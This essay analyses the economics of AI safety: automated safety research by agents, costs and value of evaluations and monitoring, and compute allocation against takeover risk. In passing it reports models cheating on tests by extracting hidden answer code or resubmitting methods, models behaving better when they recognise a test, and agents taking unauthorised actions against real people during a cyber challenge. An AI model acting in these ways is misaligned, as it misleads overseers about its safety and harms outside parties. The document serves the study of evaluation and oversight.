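Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

An agent costs about $4 an hour in inference, so five agents running for 6.4 hours cost about $130, while one idea from a person could cost $1,200. A full 48-hour run of five agents costs about $960, or roughly $6 for each of about 150 methods. These figures exclude the cost of the chips used for training and the staff who built the system and chose the tests.

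The contest favored the agents, which could try again after every score, while the people submitted written ideas they couldn't test or revise. Picking the best of about 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and resources.

Anthropic's presentation of the results can also make the difference look larger. On deception, it reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human ideas 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

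In a separate comparison, 30 runs that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't. The agents may not need an expert to choose their starting point, at least for problems that already have good tests and a large published literature.

The experiment also gives some rare direct evidence of diminishing returns. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by score and tested four from different points in the ranking in simulated conversations. They rated the results from 1 to 10, with lower being safer. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads, a method from the middle of the ranking lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.5. The top method lowered it to 2.1, so moving from the middle of the ranking to the top improved safety very little. On deception, the top method did no better than the middle one.

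The curve seems to flatten early, but it is based on eight methods. Chen and colleagues suggest that their tests may have stopped measuring real improvement, or that small models can't get much safer with half an hour of training. The returns could also be logarithmic, which would look much the same with so few data points.

### Trading people for compute

When agents do the work, research on failures that have good tests seems to be limited by compute rather than by the number of researchers. Anthropic's April experiment cost about $18,000, including training, for 800 hours of agents' work, or $22 an hour. An organisation with enough chips could expand that kind of research in days, whereas training a good researcher takes years.

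People still have to decide what to measure and to check the results. When agents improved a model against a single prompt-injection test, they closed 71 percent of the gap on that test, but they closed only 2 percent on a second test and lost 12 percent on a third. The choice of tests mattered more than the number of attempts. Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck in safety research could move from finding ideas to evaluating them.

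Suppose agents produce 100 promising results a week and an experienced researcher needs half a day to check each one. The organisation then needs ten such researchers, and non-profits already lack people with that experience.

Checking may also fail without anyone noticing. Agents cheated in 2.4 percent of the attempts Chen and colleagues examined, mostly by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. Their monitor caught those cases, and none became a reported result. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues worry more about honest mistakes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that much safety research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people spot, and a developer might then release a dangerous model in the false belief that it is safe. More automated research could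 then make the outcome worse.

The compute bill may also rise steeply for harder problems, such as failures that may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If testing one idea took 1,000 chips for a day instead of one chip for half an hour, it would use 48,000 times as much compute. Testing 150 ideas would then take 3.6 million chip-hours, or about $7 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Companies are better placed than outsiders to use agents on the models that matter most. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt had closed 65 percent of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Only Anthropic could have supplied that early version, so automation alone doesn't give universities access to such models. The result covers only the ten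 measured failures, and Anthropic's normal training has to address many others.

### When safety work makes models more capable

The usual example of spillover from safety to capability is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the main model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF to teach models goals that are hard to write down as rules.

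RLHF also made models much more useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then used RLHF to build ChatGPT. But RLHF introduced a new safety problem, because people often prefer answers that agree with them, and training on those preferences can make a model sycophantic.

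The safety tax gives one way to judge such a project. Suppose the project is worth 10 units of safety work but also advances capability as much as 40 units of capability work would. If the required tax on the extra capability is 20 percent, the project requires 8 more units of safety work, for a net gain of 2. If the tax is 30 percent, it requires 12 more, for a net loss of 2. If the developer would have found the same capability gain anyway, all 10 units count as a net gain.

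Capability spending can also benefit safety. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment are commercial models, and better ones would probably do better safety research. A company could use this argument to describe almost any capability spending as a contribution to safety, so a planner should ask which safety project needs the new capability and why the current model can't do it.

### Spending now or later

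Safety research can also lose value as models change. Cook and Corlouer assume that it loses 3 percent a year, which would halve its value in about 23 years. They based this rate on a guess that 1 to 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. Their calculation spreads the loss over 38 years, but the gap from 2022 to 2050 is 28. Using 28 years gives a loss of about 4 to 16 percent a year, and at 16 percent research loses half its value in just over four years.

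Different kinds of work will lose value at different rates. A fix for one model's behaviour may be useless for its successor, and tests become too easy as models improve. The value of training a researcher who can later supervise others probably lasts much longer.

These losses, investment returns and the prospect of better AI agents are all reasons to wait. Cotton-Barratt adds that some safety work may be impossible until models are capable enough. But some safety work may also need years of thought that more money can't shorten.

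Diminishing returns within each year are a strong reason to start early. With an exponent of 0.3, spending $10 million a year for ten years produces five times as much research as spending $100 million in a single year. Investing the $100 million at 8.5 percent for ten years would turn it into $226 million, but spending that in one year would still produce only about a quarter as much research as the steady programme. This calculation ignores the loss of value over time and assumes the curve stays the same, which cheap automated research might change.

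Cook and Corlouer put these considerations together and conclude that funders should spend between 5 and 35 percent of their capital each year, when the actual rate was at most 3 percent. The best rate depends mainly on when AGI arrives and how hard the safety problem is:

- If the median arrival date is 2030, funders should spend about 25 percent a year if safety is easy and 35 percent if it is hard.
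- If it is 2050, the rates are about 15 percent if safety is easy and 5 percent if it is hard, because funders need to save until they can afford to reach the steep part of the S-curve.

The best schedule improves the score over spending a flat 4 percent a year by 39 percent in the most favourable case and by less than 2 percent in the least favourable. The model treats all funders as one and assumes their spending doesn't affect when AGI arrives. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune made up more than half of its estimate of available money, and his companies collapsed a few weeks later.

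*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* uses a simpler model and favors slower spending. It concludes that funders should invest everything while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, then spend about 3 percent a year once the median AGI date is within a few decades. Saving is less risky in this model because money left over after AGI arrives can still do good, whereas Cook and Corlouer give leftover money no value.

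A company can't wait as easily, because it can't save unused hours on rented chips for the next month. It can still give the safety team less compute now and promise more later, but the team would need a good reason to trust that promise.

### A thousand times more money

Impatient_Longtermist claims that safety is underfunded by a factor of more than 1,000, based on comparing global spending of just over $100 million in 2024 with Jones's published estimate for the United States. In Jones's baseline, that estimate falls to zero once the units match. The spending figure also looks too low for 2026, since Anthropic's safety compute alone may have cost about $360 million in half a year. Adding a full year of compute at that rate to the 2024 figure would reduce the gap at the lower end of Jones's estimate from a factor of about 2,900 to about 350.

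Even a thousandfold gap would be little evidence of how much money the field can use well. For every dollar of a thousandfold increase to be worth spending, the next dollar today would have to be worth at least $1,000 on a logarithmic curve, about $126 on a power law with an exponent of 0.3, or $32 on a square-root curve. On the 0.3 curve, the whole increase would produce only eight times as much research.

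Another objection, from a commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post, is that some global health charities save a life for about $5,000, while Jones values a life at $10 million, 2,000 times as much. For a donor who could give to either global health or AI safety, safety spending would have to save lives far more cheaply than Jones's method requires. Impatient_Longtermist replies that the method is meant for governments, which already value their citizens' lives in this way.

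The supply of researchers also limits how fast safety spending can usefully grow. Suppose each senior researcher can train three juniors over three years, and one stays in the field and becomes able to supervise others. The number of supervisors then doubles every three years, and a thousandfold increase takes thirty years. Spending could grow faster if it went to compute for automated research, as long as someone could check the results.

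Safety can be badly underfunded and still be unable to use a thousand times more money this year. If spending doubled annually, $100 million would become $3.2 billion in five years and pass $100 billion in ten. A large funder could plan for such growth, pay early for supervisors and good tests, and compare the newest projects' results with those of older ones each year. If the newest projects achieve nearly as much per dollar, the budget can keep growing.

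## Budgeting for evaluation and monitoring

Comparing projects by results per dollar works better for safety research than for evaluation, because a test that finds no problems can still be worth the money. A planner needs to know how much the test costs, including expenses other than compute, and how much it should improve a decision.

### The parts of an evaluation

To test, for example, whether a model can do long technical jobs without help, someone has to design the tasks, time people doing them, run the model and read what it did. Outsiders may also need access to check the result. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, summarises the results of such tests as a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model is expected to succeed at a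 given rate, such as half the time.

The prices below are invented, except the $60 for a model's attempt. That is 3 percent of a person's $2,000 wage for the same task, the ratio that Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, estimates for tasks that frontier models complete about half the time.

| Part | Assumption | Cost | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing tasks | 30 tasks, 40 hours each at $100 an hour | $120,000 | Once |
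| Timing people | 5 attempts at each 20-hour task, at $100 an hour | $300,000 | Once |
| Running the model | 10 attempts at each task, $60 each | $18,000 | For each model |
| Expert review | Half an hour per attempt at $150 an hour | $22,500 | For each model |
| Outside access | 200 hours of staff support at $150, plus a second set of runs | $48,000 | For each model |

The suite costs $420,000 to build and $88,500 each time the organisation uses it. If it serves four models, the full cost is about $194,000 per model. If it becomes too easy after two models, the full cost is about $299,000 per model.

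Timing people on tasks is the largest item, and evaluators have found ways to spend less on it. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR let its paid testers drop tasks they weren't making progress on, mostly stopped them at eight hours, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Someone who needed twelve hours was therefore usually left out of the average, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's explanation that very few of its tasks heavily penalize a single mistake, partly because leaving such tasks out makes human timings cheaper. Real work can be less forgiving, so this saving may have made the models look better than they are.

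Some tests avoid these costs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test for which the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. Because the problems are unsolved, there are no human times to measure. Models submit proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them, so no expert has to grade the answers. But Lean can make a problem much harder, so a model could solve a problem and still fail the test. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, while the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

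AI doesn't yet seem able to take over the work of designing evaluations. When METR asked models to invent new ones, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

### What it costs to run the model

Epoch gives each model one attempt at each Erdős problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt, so a full run costs at most $20,400. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in its full run. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which raised the number of solved problems to five and the cost of all attempts to over $220,000. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, and at most about $5,400 together. At least 97 percent of the money therefore went to failed attempts, and nobody could have known beforehand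 which attempts would fail.

Evaluation prices vary widely. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a guest article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, puts the cost of one run through 50 coding problems at $4 to $1,600, depending on the model and the software around it. PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. Grading accounts for $1,320 of that, but grading with a stronger model would cost about $16,600, twice as much as running the agent.

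Repeating a test multiplies its cost. Running nine benchmarks once on nine models cost about $40,000, so eight runs would cost about $320,000. Repeats can be worth paying for because they show how consistently an agent succeeds. On one customer-service test, the success rate fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when an agent had to succeed in all eight runs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reports lower costs for its cybersecurity tasks. In its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Ten attempts at each of 78 tasks would therefore cost about $7,800. Longer exercises cost more. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley cites an AISI paper's figure of about $80 for Claude Opus 4.6's best attempt at a 32-step simulated network attack.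 That attempt used 100 million tokens and took around ten hours. AISI averaged ten runs for that model, so the whole exercise may have cost about $800. Bowley notes that Claude Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, so ten runs of the same length would cost about $4,000.

### How large a budget each attempt needs

A low token limit can lead an evaluation to underestimate a model. AISI long used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time, while acknowledging that this understated the capabilities of the best ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of frontier models, at an 80 percent success rate, from roughly 2 hours to 14.

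AISI found that agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, gives an example from machine learning in which agents spend at most a few dollars on tasks that would cost hundreds of dollars in human labour. But more tokens don't always help. On a healthcare test, every model AISI tried levelled off within its usual budget.

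AISI and the security firm Irregular suggest looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the limit on each attempt rises, this cost first falls because more attempts succeed, then rises because attempts that will fail anyway run for longer. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible budget for estimating what a task normally costs. Testers looking for dangerous abilities should probably keep raising the limit until the model stops solving new tasks, because a determined attacker could spend more.

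Budgets for testing the best model also have to grow. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied three benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but the price of running the best model available at each date rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both can be true because newer models use far more tokens. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the bill rises tenfold.

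At those rates, a run that costs $20,000 this year would cost between $60,000 and $360,000 next year. The range is wide partly because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. When Gundlach and colleagues looked at all models, not just the best, they found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose.

Running fewer tasks can reduce the cost of evaluation. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) describes a way of choosing a fifth of a coding benchmark that cut the cost of one model's run from $225 to $47, with an error of 0.8 percentage points in the model's estimated success rate. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead stops attempts early when a classifier can predict how they will end, which is useful for teams that repeat a test after every change to an agent. But *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a partial run can save money while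 covering the wrong groups of tasks. If three tasks out of 100 test a dangerous skill, a random sample of 20 will miss all three about half the time. A company could use the small sample during development and the full suite before release.

### Tests wear out

METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January. It removed 15 tasks and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or models could cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Even with the new tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon could have been anywhere from 170 to 729 minutes.

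The best models could soon do almost all of the expanded suite, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, describes as "now nearly saturated". METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

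AISI had the same problem with its cybersecurity suite. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored nearly 100 percent on it. The Erdős test, by contrast, is losing usable problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Epoch announced the test on 1 September and that people or AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October. Later models may learn those solutions in training. Epoch can leave out the solved problems when it compares new models, but then it has fewer left to test them on.

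A planner can depreciate a test suite like equipment. A $420,000 suite that lasts eight months costs $630,000 a year, not counting the cost of running models on it. Its replacement will probably cost more. The length of task that frontier models can complete has doubled about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year, and Ord points out that paying a person to do an 8-hour task costs about eight times as much as a 1-hour task. In the example, timing people on one 20-hour task costs $10,000. A year later, the equivalent task would take 160 hours and cost $80,000 to time.

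Expert judges may be even harder to replace than tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that demand for them rises as models improve, but that training them takes years of professional practice, which money can't shorten. Tests also need repairs. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems in its original FrontierMath benchmark and removed another 12, according to systems-analysis.ru, an online reference site. A testing budget should therefore include money for maintaining tests and for designing the next suite before the current one stops being useful.

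### Paying for outside access

An outside evaluator needs access to the model, usage credits and staff who can answer questions. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days and tested it on five tasks, under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, which METR then approved. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Outside testing under these terms is useful but not fully independent.

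Donations fund METR, and the companies it tests provide access and tokens. Its operating budget was about $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala Digital's profile of the organisation, *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*. Anthropic spends about that much on compute every two hours at its latest rate. METR's founder, Barnes, has written that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree, especially given what AI companies pay. A developer that wants more outside testing may therefore also need donors to fund the evaluators' salaries, because taking the developer's money could make the evaluators less independent.

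Evaluators with deeper access may reach different conclusions. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a study in which METR spent months inside Anthropic and estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the report it published with Opus 5.5. The two estimates are compatible, but METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the longer study that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind METR's conclusions, so outsiders can't fully check them.

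### What monitoring costs

Monitoring costs money each time it runs and each time a person investigates an alarm. OpenAI estimated the cost of monitoring its own agents at roughly 20 percent of the inference monitored. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) cites 10 to 15 percent of an organisation's total spending on running models as typical for evaluation in which another model grades an agent's steps. These estimates cover different things, so a company should measure its own costs.

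Suppose a company runs 10 million agent sessions a month at 50 cents each. An automated checker that adds 10 percent to that bill costs $500,000 a month. If it flags one session in 1,000 and a person spends 15 minutes reviewing each flagged session at $60 an hour, the reviews cost $150,000. If it flags one in 100, they cost $1.5 million, three times as much as the checker. A slightly more expensive checker with fewer false alarms could lower the total bill.

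The company could also run a cheaper checker first. Suppose this checker costs 2 percent of inference and sends 5 percent of sessions to the better checker, and the better checker still flags one session in 1,000 overall. The automated checks then cost $125,000 instead of $500,000. But suppose also that 100 sessions a month are harmful and the better checker alone would catch 90 of them. If the cheaper checker misses a fifth of those 90, the company catches only 72. It saves $375,000 and misses 18 more harmful sessions, so the change is worthwhile only if a missed session does less than about $21,000 of harm on average.

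A monitor may also need upgrading when the agents improve. In METR's experiments, detection depended on the monitor's capability relative to the agent's. A company that gives its agents a better model but leaves the monitor unchanged may catch less, even though its monitoring costs appear the same.

The budget should also include a reserve for incidents, including any that testing itself causes. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but then had to investigate all the runs. If a serious investigation takes ten people two weeks, staff time alone might cost $100,000, which is more than a round of model testing in the earlier example.

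### What a test is worth

Suppose a company gains $10 billion from releasing a model if it is safe and loses $100 billion if it isn't, and the chance that it is unsafe is 5 percent. Without a test, releasing the model is worth 0.95 × $10 billion − 0.05 × $100 billion = $4.5 billion on average, so the company releases it.

With a perfect test, the company would release only safe models and earn 0.95 × $10 billion = $9.5 billion on average. The test is therefore worth $5 billion, the expected loss it prevents.

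Now suppose the test catches 60 percent of unsafe models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. The calculation has these steps:

1. A model fails 12.5 percent of the time. Of the models that fail, 24 percent are unsafe, so releasing one would lose $16.4 billion on average and the company holds it back.
2. A model passes 87.5 percent of the time. Of those that pass, about 2.3 percent are unsafe, and releasing one is worth about $7.5 billion.
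3. Following the test is therefore worth 0.875 × $7.5 billion, or about $6.55 billion. That is $2.05 billion more than releasing without a test.

If a model has only a 1 percent chance of being unsafe before testing, the same test is worth nothing, because the company would release the model whatever the result. Only 5.7 percent of the models that fail would be unsafe, and releasing one would still gain $3.7 billion on average. With these stakes, a failure should stop a release only if it raises the chance that the model is unsafe above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

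| Chance the model is unsafe | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release, worth $8.9 billion | $1.0 billion | Nothing |
| 5% | Release, worth $4.5 billion | $5.0 billion | $2.05 billion |
| 9% | Release, worth $0.1 billion | $9.0 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 20% | Don't release | $8.0 billion | Nothing |

If the chance is 20 percent, even a pass doesn't justify release, so the company holds the model back whatever the result. The imperfect test is worth most when the company is close to undecided about release, and it has no value if the chance is below about 1.6 percent or above about 18 percent.

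The company can decide how much testing to buy by estimating what a better test would be worth. If a model has a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, raising the share of unsafe models the test catches by one percentage point is worth $50 million, and lowering the share of safe models it wrongly fails by one point is worth $95 million. Testing one model in the earlier example cost about $194,000, including its share of the cost of building the suite, so testing fees hardly matter by comparison. Delay does matter, because if the test held up release by six weeks, the company would lose $0.66 billion in profit by the earlier estimate, or about a third of the test's value.

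The test's value also depends on what the company can do after a model fails it. In the 1 percent case, suppose the company could pause for six weeks and find out for certain whether the model was safe. Only 10.5 percent of models would need the pause, so it would cost about $0.07 billion on average and prevent $0.6 billion of expected losses. The test would then be worth $0.53 billion instead of nothing. A cheap first test can be worth buying if a slower, more accurate one follows a failure.

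The test's value to the company also depends on who bears the loss. If the company would pay only $20 billion of the $100 billion loss, it would still expect to gain $2.8 billion by releasing a model that failed the test, despite the 5 percent chance of that loss. The test is then worth nothing to the company, even though acting on it would save society as a whole about $2 billion. A better test may change nothing unless the company has to bear more of the loss or someone else can stop the release.

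### Tests that can't change a decision

Before paying for a test, a planner should ask which results would lead someone to act differently. If none would, the test has no value of information. METR noted that its work on Opus 5.5 wasn't meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so no particular result would automatically have stopped the release, though the findings could still have influenced the people deciding.

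Such a test may be worth buying for other reasons. It can help research by showing how models fail, in which case the research budget could pay for it. It can also give customers, investors or lawmakers evidence for their own decisions. Its value then depends on those decisions and on whether the developer publishes the result.

A test can also make the training team more careful. In the example, lowering the chance of an unsafe model from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is worth $220 million, so a test that had this effect would be valuable even if every model passed. But the team has to expect a failure to have consequences. If it knows the company will release a model that fails, the test's effect on the team probably depends on publicity or a regulator.

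### Late tests, aware models and false reassurance

A test is worth less if its result arrives after the decision it could have changed. If the result arrives after release, when half of the gain or loss has already happened, withdrawing a failed model prevents only the remaining half of the loss, and the test's value falls from $2.05 billion to about $1 billion. Testing just before release is also too late to prevent harm from a model that staff already use inside the company. It is better to test at several points, including before internal use, and to write down beforehand which results would stop the work.

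Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to METR's progress report, AI systems are typically aware that they are being tested and can choose to behave better, and they do. If half of the unsafe models that the test would have caught pass because of this, the catch rate falls from 60 to 30 percent and the test's value from $2.05 billion to $0.55 billion. Below a catch rate of 19 percent, the test is worth nothing. METR is considering highly realistic simulations, as well as tools that detect when a model is reasoning about being tested, but it doesn't know whether simulations can be made realistic enough.

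Models can also cheat to get a higher score. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. Cutting expert review is therefore a poor way to save money, because without it a precise score may mean very little.

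A test can leave a company worse off than having no test if the company overestimates it and takes more risk as a result. Suppose the company believes that its test catches 60 percent of unsafe models, but the true figure is 30 percent. After a pass, it releases the model more widely, which raises the possible gain to $13 billion and the possible loss to $200 billion. The company expects this approach to be worth about $7.1 billion on average, including cases where the model fails the test and is not released. The true average is $4.1 billion, less than the $4.5 billion it could expect from an ordinary release with no test.

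A company can reduce this danger by checking how often its testers catch a dangerous model. It could train several small models to have a known dangerous behaviour, mix them with ordinary ones, and count how many the testers find. If they find 6 of 20 dangerous models, that is some evidence that the catch rate is nearer 30 percent than 60, although a more capable model might hide the same behaviour better.

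## Taking safety compute from customers or from capability research

A company whose chips are all busy can get compute for more safety research or testing by serving customers less or slowing its capability research. Gan compares these two sources in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a November 2026 preprint and the most direct model of the choice.

The paper takes the position of a regulator who decides how one leading company divides its compute. The regulator wants to minimize the chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, without reducing customers' service by more than a set amount or delaying any capability milestone by more than 12 months.

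### Where the assumptions come from

Gan takes the main risk figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published on 5 August 2026. One proposal would require each frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research.

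Companies would have to publish the results of the safety work and most of its code. This makes it less of a problem that safety research is hard to tell from capability research, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to be harmless even if companies spent it all on capability, and raise it once the rules worked.

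The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes that if automated AI research passes a risk threshold, policy should encourage companies to move resources from the dangerous activities to inference and new applications, or to research that makes further automation safer.

The AI Futures Project also gives a worked example covering the time between an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates coding, and an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. In the example, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors held each company below a monthly risk limit, the chance might fall to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three companies, the limit would be roughly 1 percent a month for each if the period still lasted 18 months. If the limit stretched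 the period to 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.6 percent a month to keep the total at 40 percent.

These illustrative figures come from people who spent less than a week on the proposals and describe themselves as highly uncertain. Gan keeps the 18 months and the 75 percent, but treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, which is a different policy. This choice determines how productive safety research is in the model.

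### Pace, knowledge and hazard

Gan's reference case, called "full speed", allocates 50 percent of compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Three equations describe what happens when those shares change.

The first sets the pace of progress, which depends on how much compute capability research gets and how useful the current model is as a researcher:

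pace = φ(F) × √(xK)

F is capability, running from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. φ(F) is the current model's productivity as a researcher, which rises tenfold between the two milestones.

Halving the research share cuts the pace to 71 percent, which would add 7.5 months if total compute stayed the same. But compute keeps growing, so the slower company has more chips when it reaches each later stage. After taking the square root, research capacity doubles every 12 months, and the work needed to finish is 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83 units. With half the research share, the company finishes when 2^(t/12) − 1 equals 1.83 × √2, where t is the time in months. This gives 22.1 months instead of 18, a delay of 4.1 months.

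The same equation gives a rough test of the AI Futures Project's proposal. Cutting research from 50 to 5 percent of compute would delay completion by about 15 months, which exceeds the 12-month limit. That limit reflects the project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. The project assumes that the published safety work would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which would reduce the delay to about 10 months.

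The second equation describes safety knowledge, S, which grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½√(s/0.05))

where s is the safety share. Half of the learning at the reference share needs no dedicated compute, because the company also learns from studying models it has already put to work. The other half has square-root returns. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent raises the bracket from 1 to 1.21, so the company learns about a fifth faster.

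The third equation gives the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet:

hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × pace) × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is state risk, the danger that someone misuses the model, or that it acts against its developers' intentions, during each month spent at a capability level. The second is step risk, the danger from each gain in capability, however quickly it comes. Safety knowledge reduces both risks by the same proportion. At the reference share, the company learns enough to halve the hazard about every eight months. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

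Progress accelerates in this model, so most of the hazard comes late. At full speed, the company takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and only three months to cover the second, where Gan places three-quarters of the hazard.

### What customers can pay for

The value customers receive depends on the model's quality and, again, on the square root of the compute they get, so the first cuts to their compute cause fairly small losses. In the main case, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the 18 months. Their compute can then shrink by about 22 percent, from 45 to 35.2 percent of the total, since 0.885² is about 0.78. The freed compute raises the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent.

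Learning speeds up by 36 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. Capability research still gets half of the compute, so no model is delayed.

Spending more of the safety compute early lowers the risk further, for the same loss of service:

| Rule | Safety share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| One constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
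| Two stages | 25.8% for about 12 months, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% by about month 15 | 51.0% |

"Early" here still means most of the 18 months. By month 15, just before the most dangerous stretch, the extra knowledge built up under the two-stage rule cuts the hazard by 48 percent compared with full speed, while the constant rule cuts it by 37 percent. Early safety work also takes less service away from customers, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then, and each percentage point of compute provides less service.

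The result depends partly on the model's assumption that learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount. A 5 percent share produces the same learning at the end of the period as at the start, even though it contains eight times as much compute by then. If learning depended on the amount instead, one of the reasons to allocate compute to safety early would disappear.

The AI Futures Project puts more weight on the later stages. It criticises constant compute shares, including those in its own proposal, because most of the extra time they provide comes while models are still relatively weak. A later slowdown would come when the risk is higher and smarter AIs could help with safety research. This argument is about when to slow down rather than when to spend safety compute, but it is a reason to doubt the assumption in Gan's baseline that better models make capability research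 ten times as productive and safety research no more productive.

Safety's share would rise relative to customers' only if safety research became more than 3.16 times as productive over the period. Gan tests a threefold rise, which falls just short. A tenfold rise, matching capability research, would exceed that minimum, but spending late would be better only if the rise also came fast enough. Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that AI agents can greatly speed up some kinds of safety research, so a tenfold rise is plausible.

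There is also a practical objection to the twelve-stage rule, which would have a company raise its safety share about sevenfold at once. Few companies would have enough experienced people to choose and check that much work, and the square-root curve doesn't account for a shortage of staff.

### When slowing research costs less

Taking a percentage point of compute from capability research delays completion by about 0.11 months, or three days. The safety team gets the same compute as it would if the point came from customers, but safety knowledge also has slightly longer to build up before each new level of capability. In the baseline, a point taken from research therefore cuts the hazard by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers.

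But the delay hurts customers too. They get each better AI model later, and they wait longer for the chips used in capability research. In the model, capability stops rising at the second milestone, so research no longer needs those chips. If customers can use all of that compute immediately, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, and each month of delay is a large loss to them. A delay hurts them much less if they can use none of it, because their share stays at 45 percent.

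Gan finds evidence for both possibilities in Anthropic's registration statement. Anthropic has a single pool of compute and unmet demand, which suggests that customers could use the freed chips, but it also warns that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

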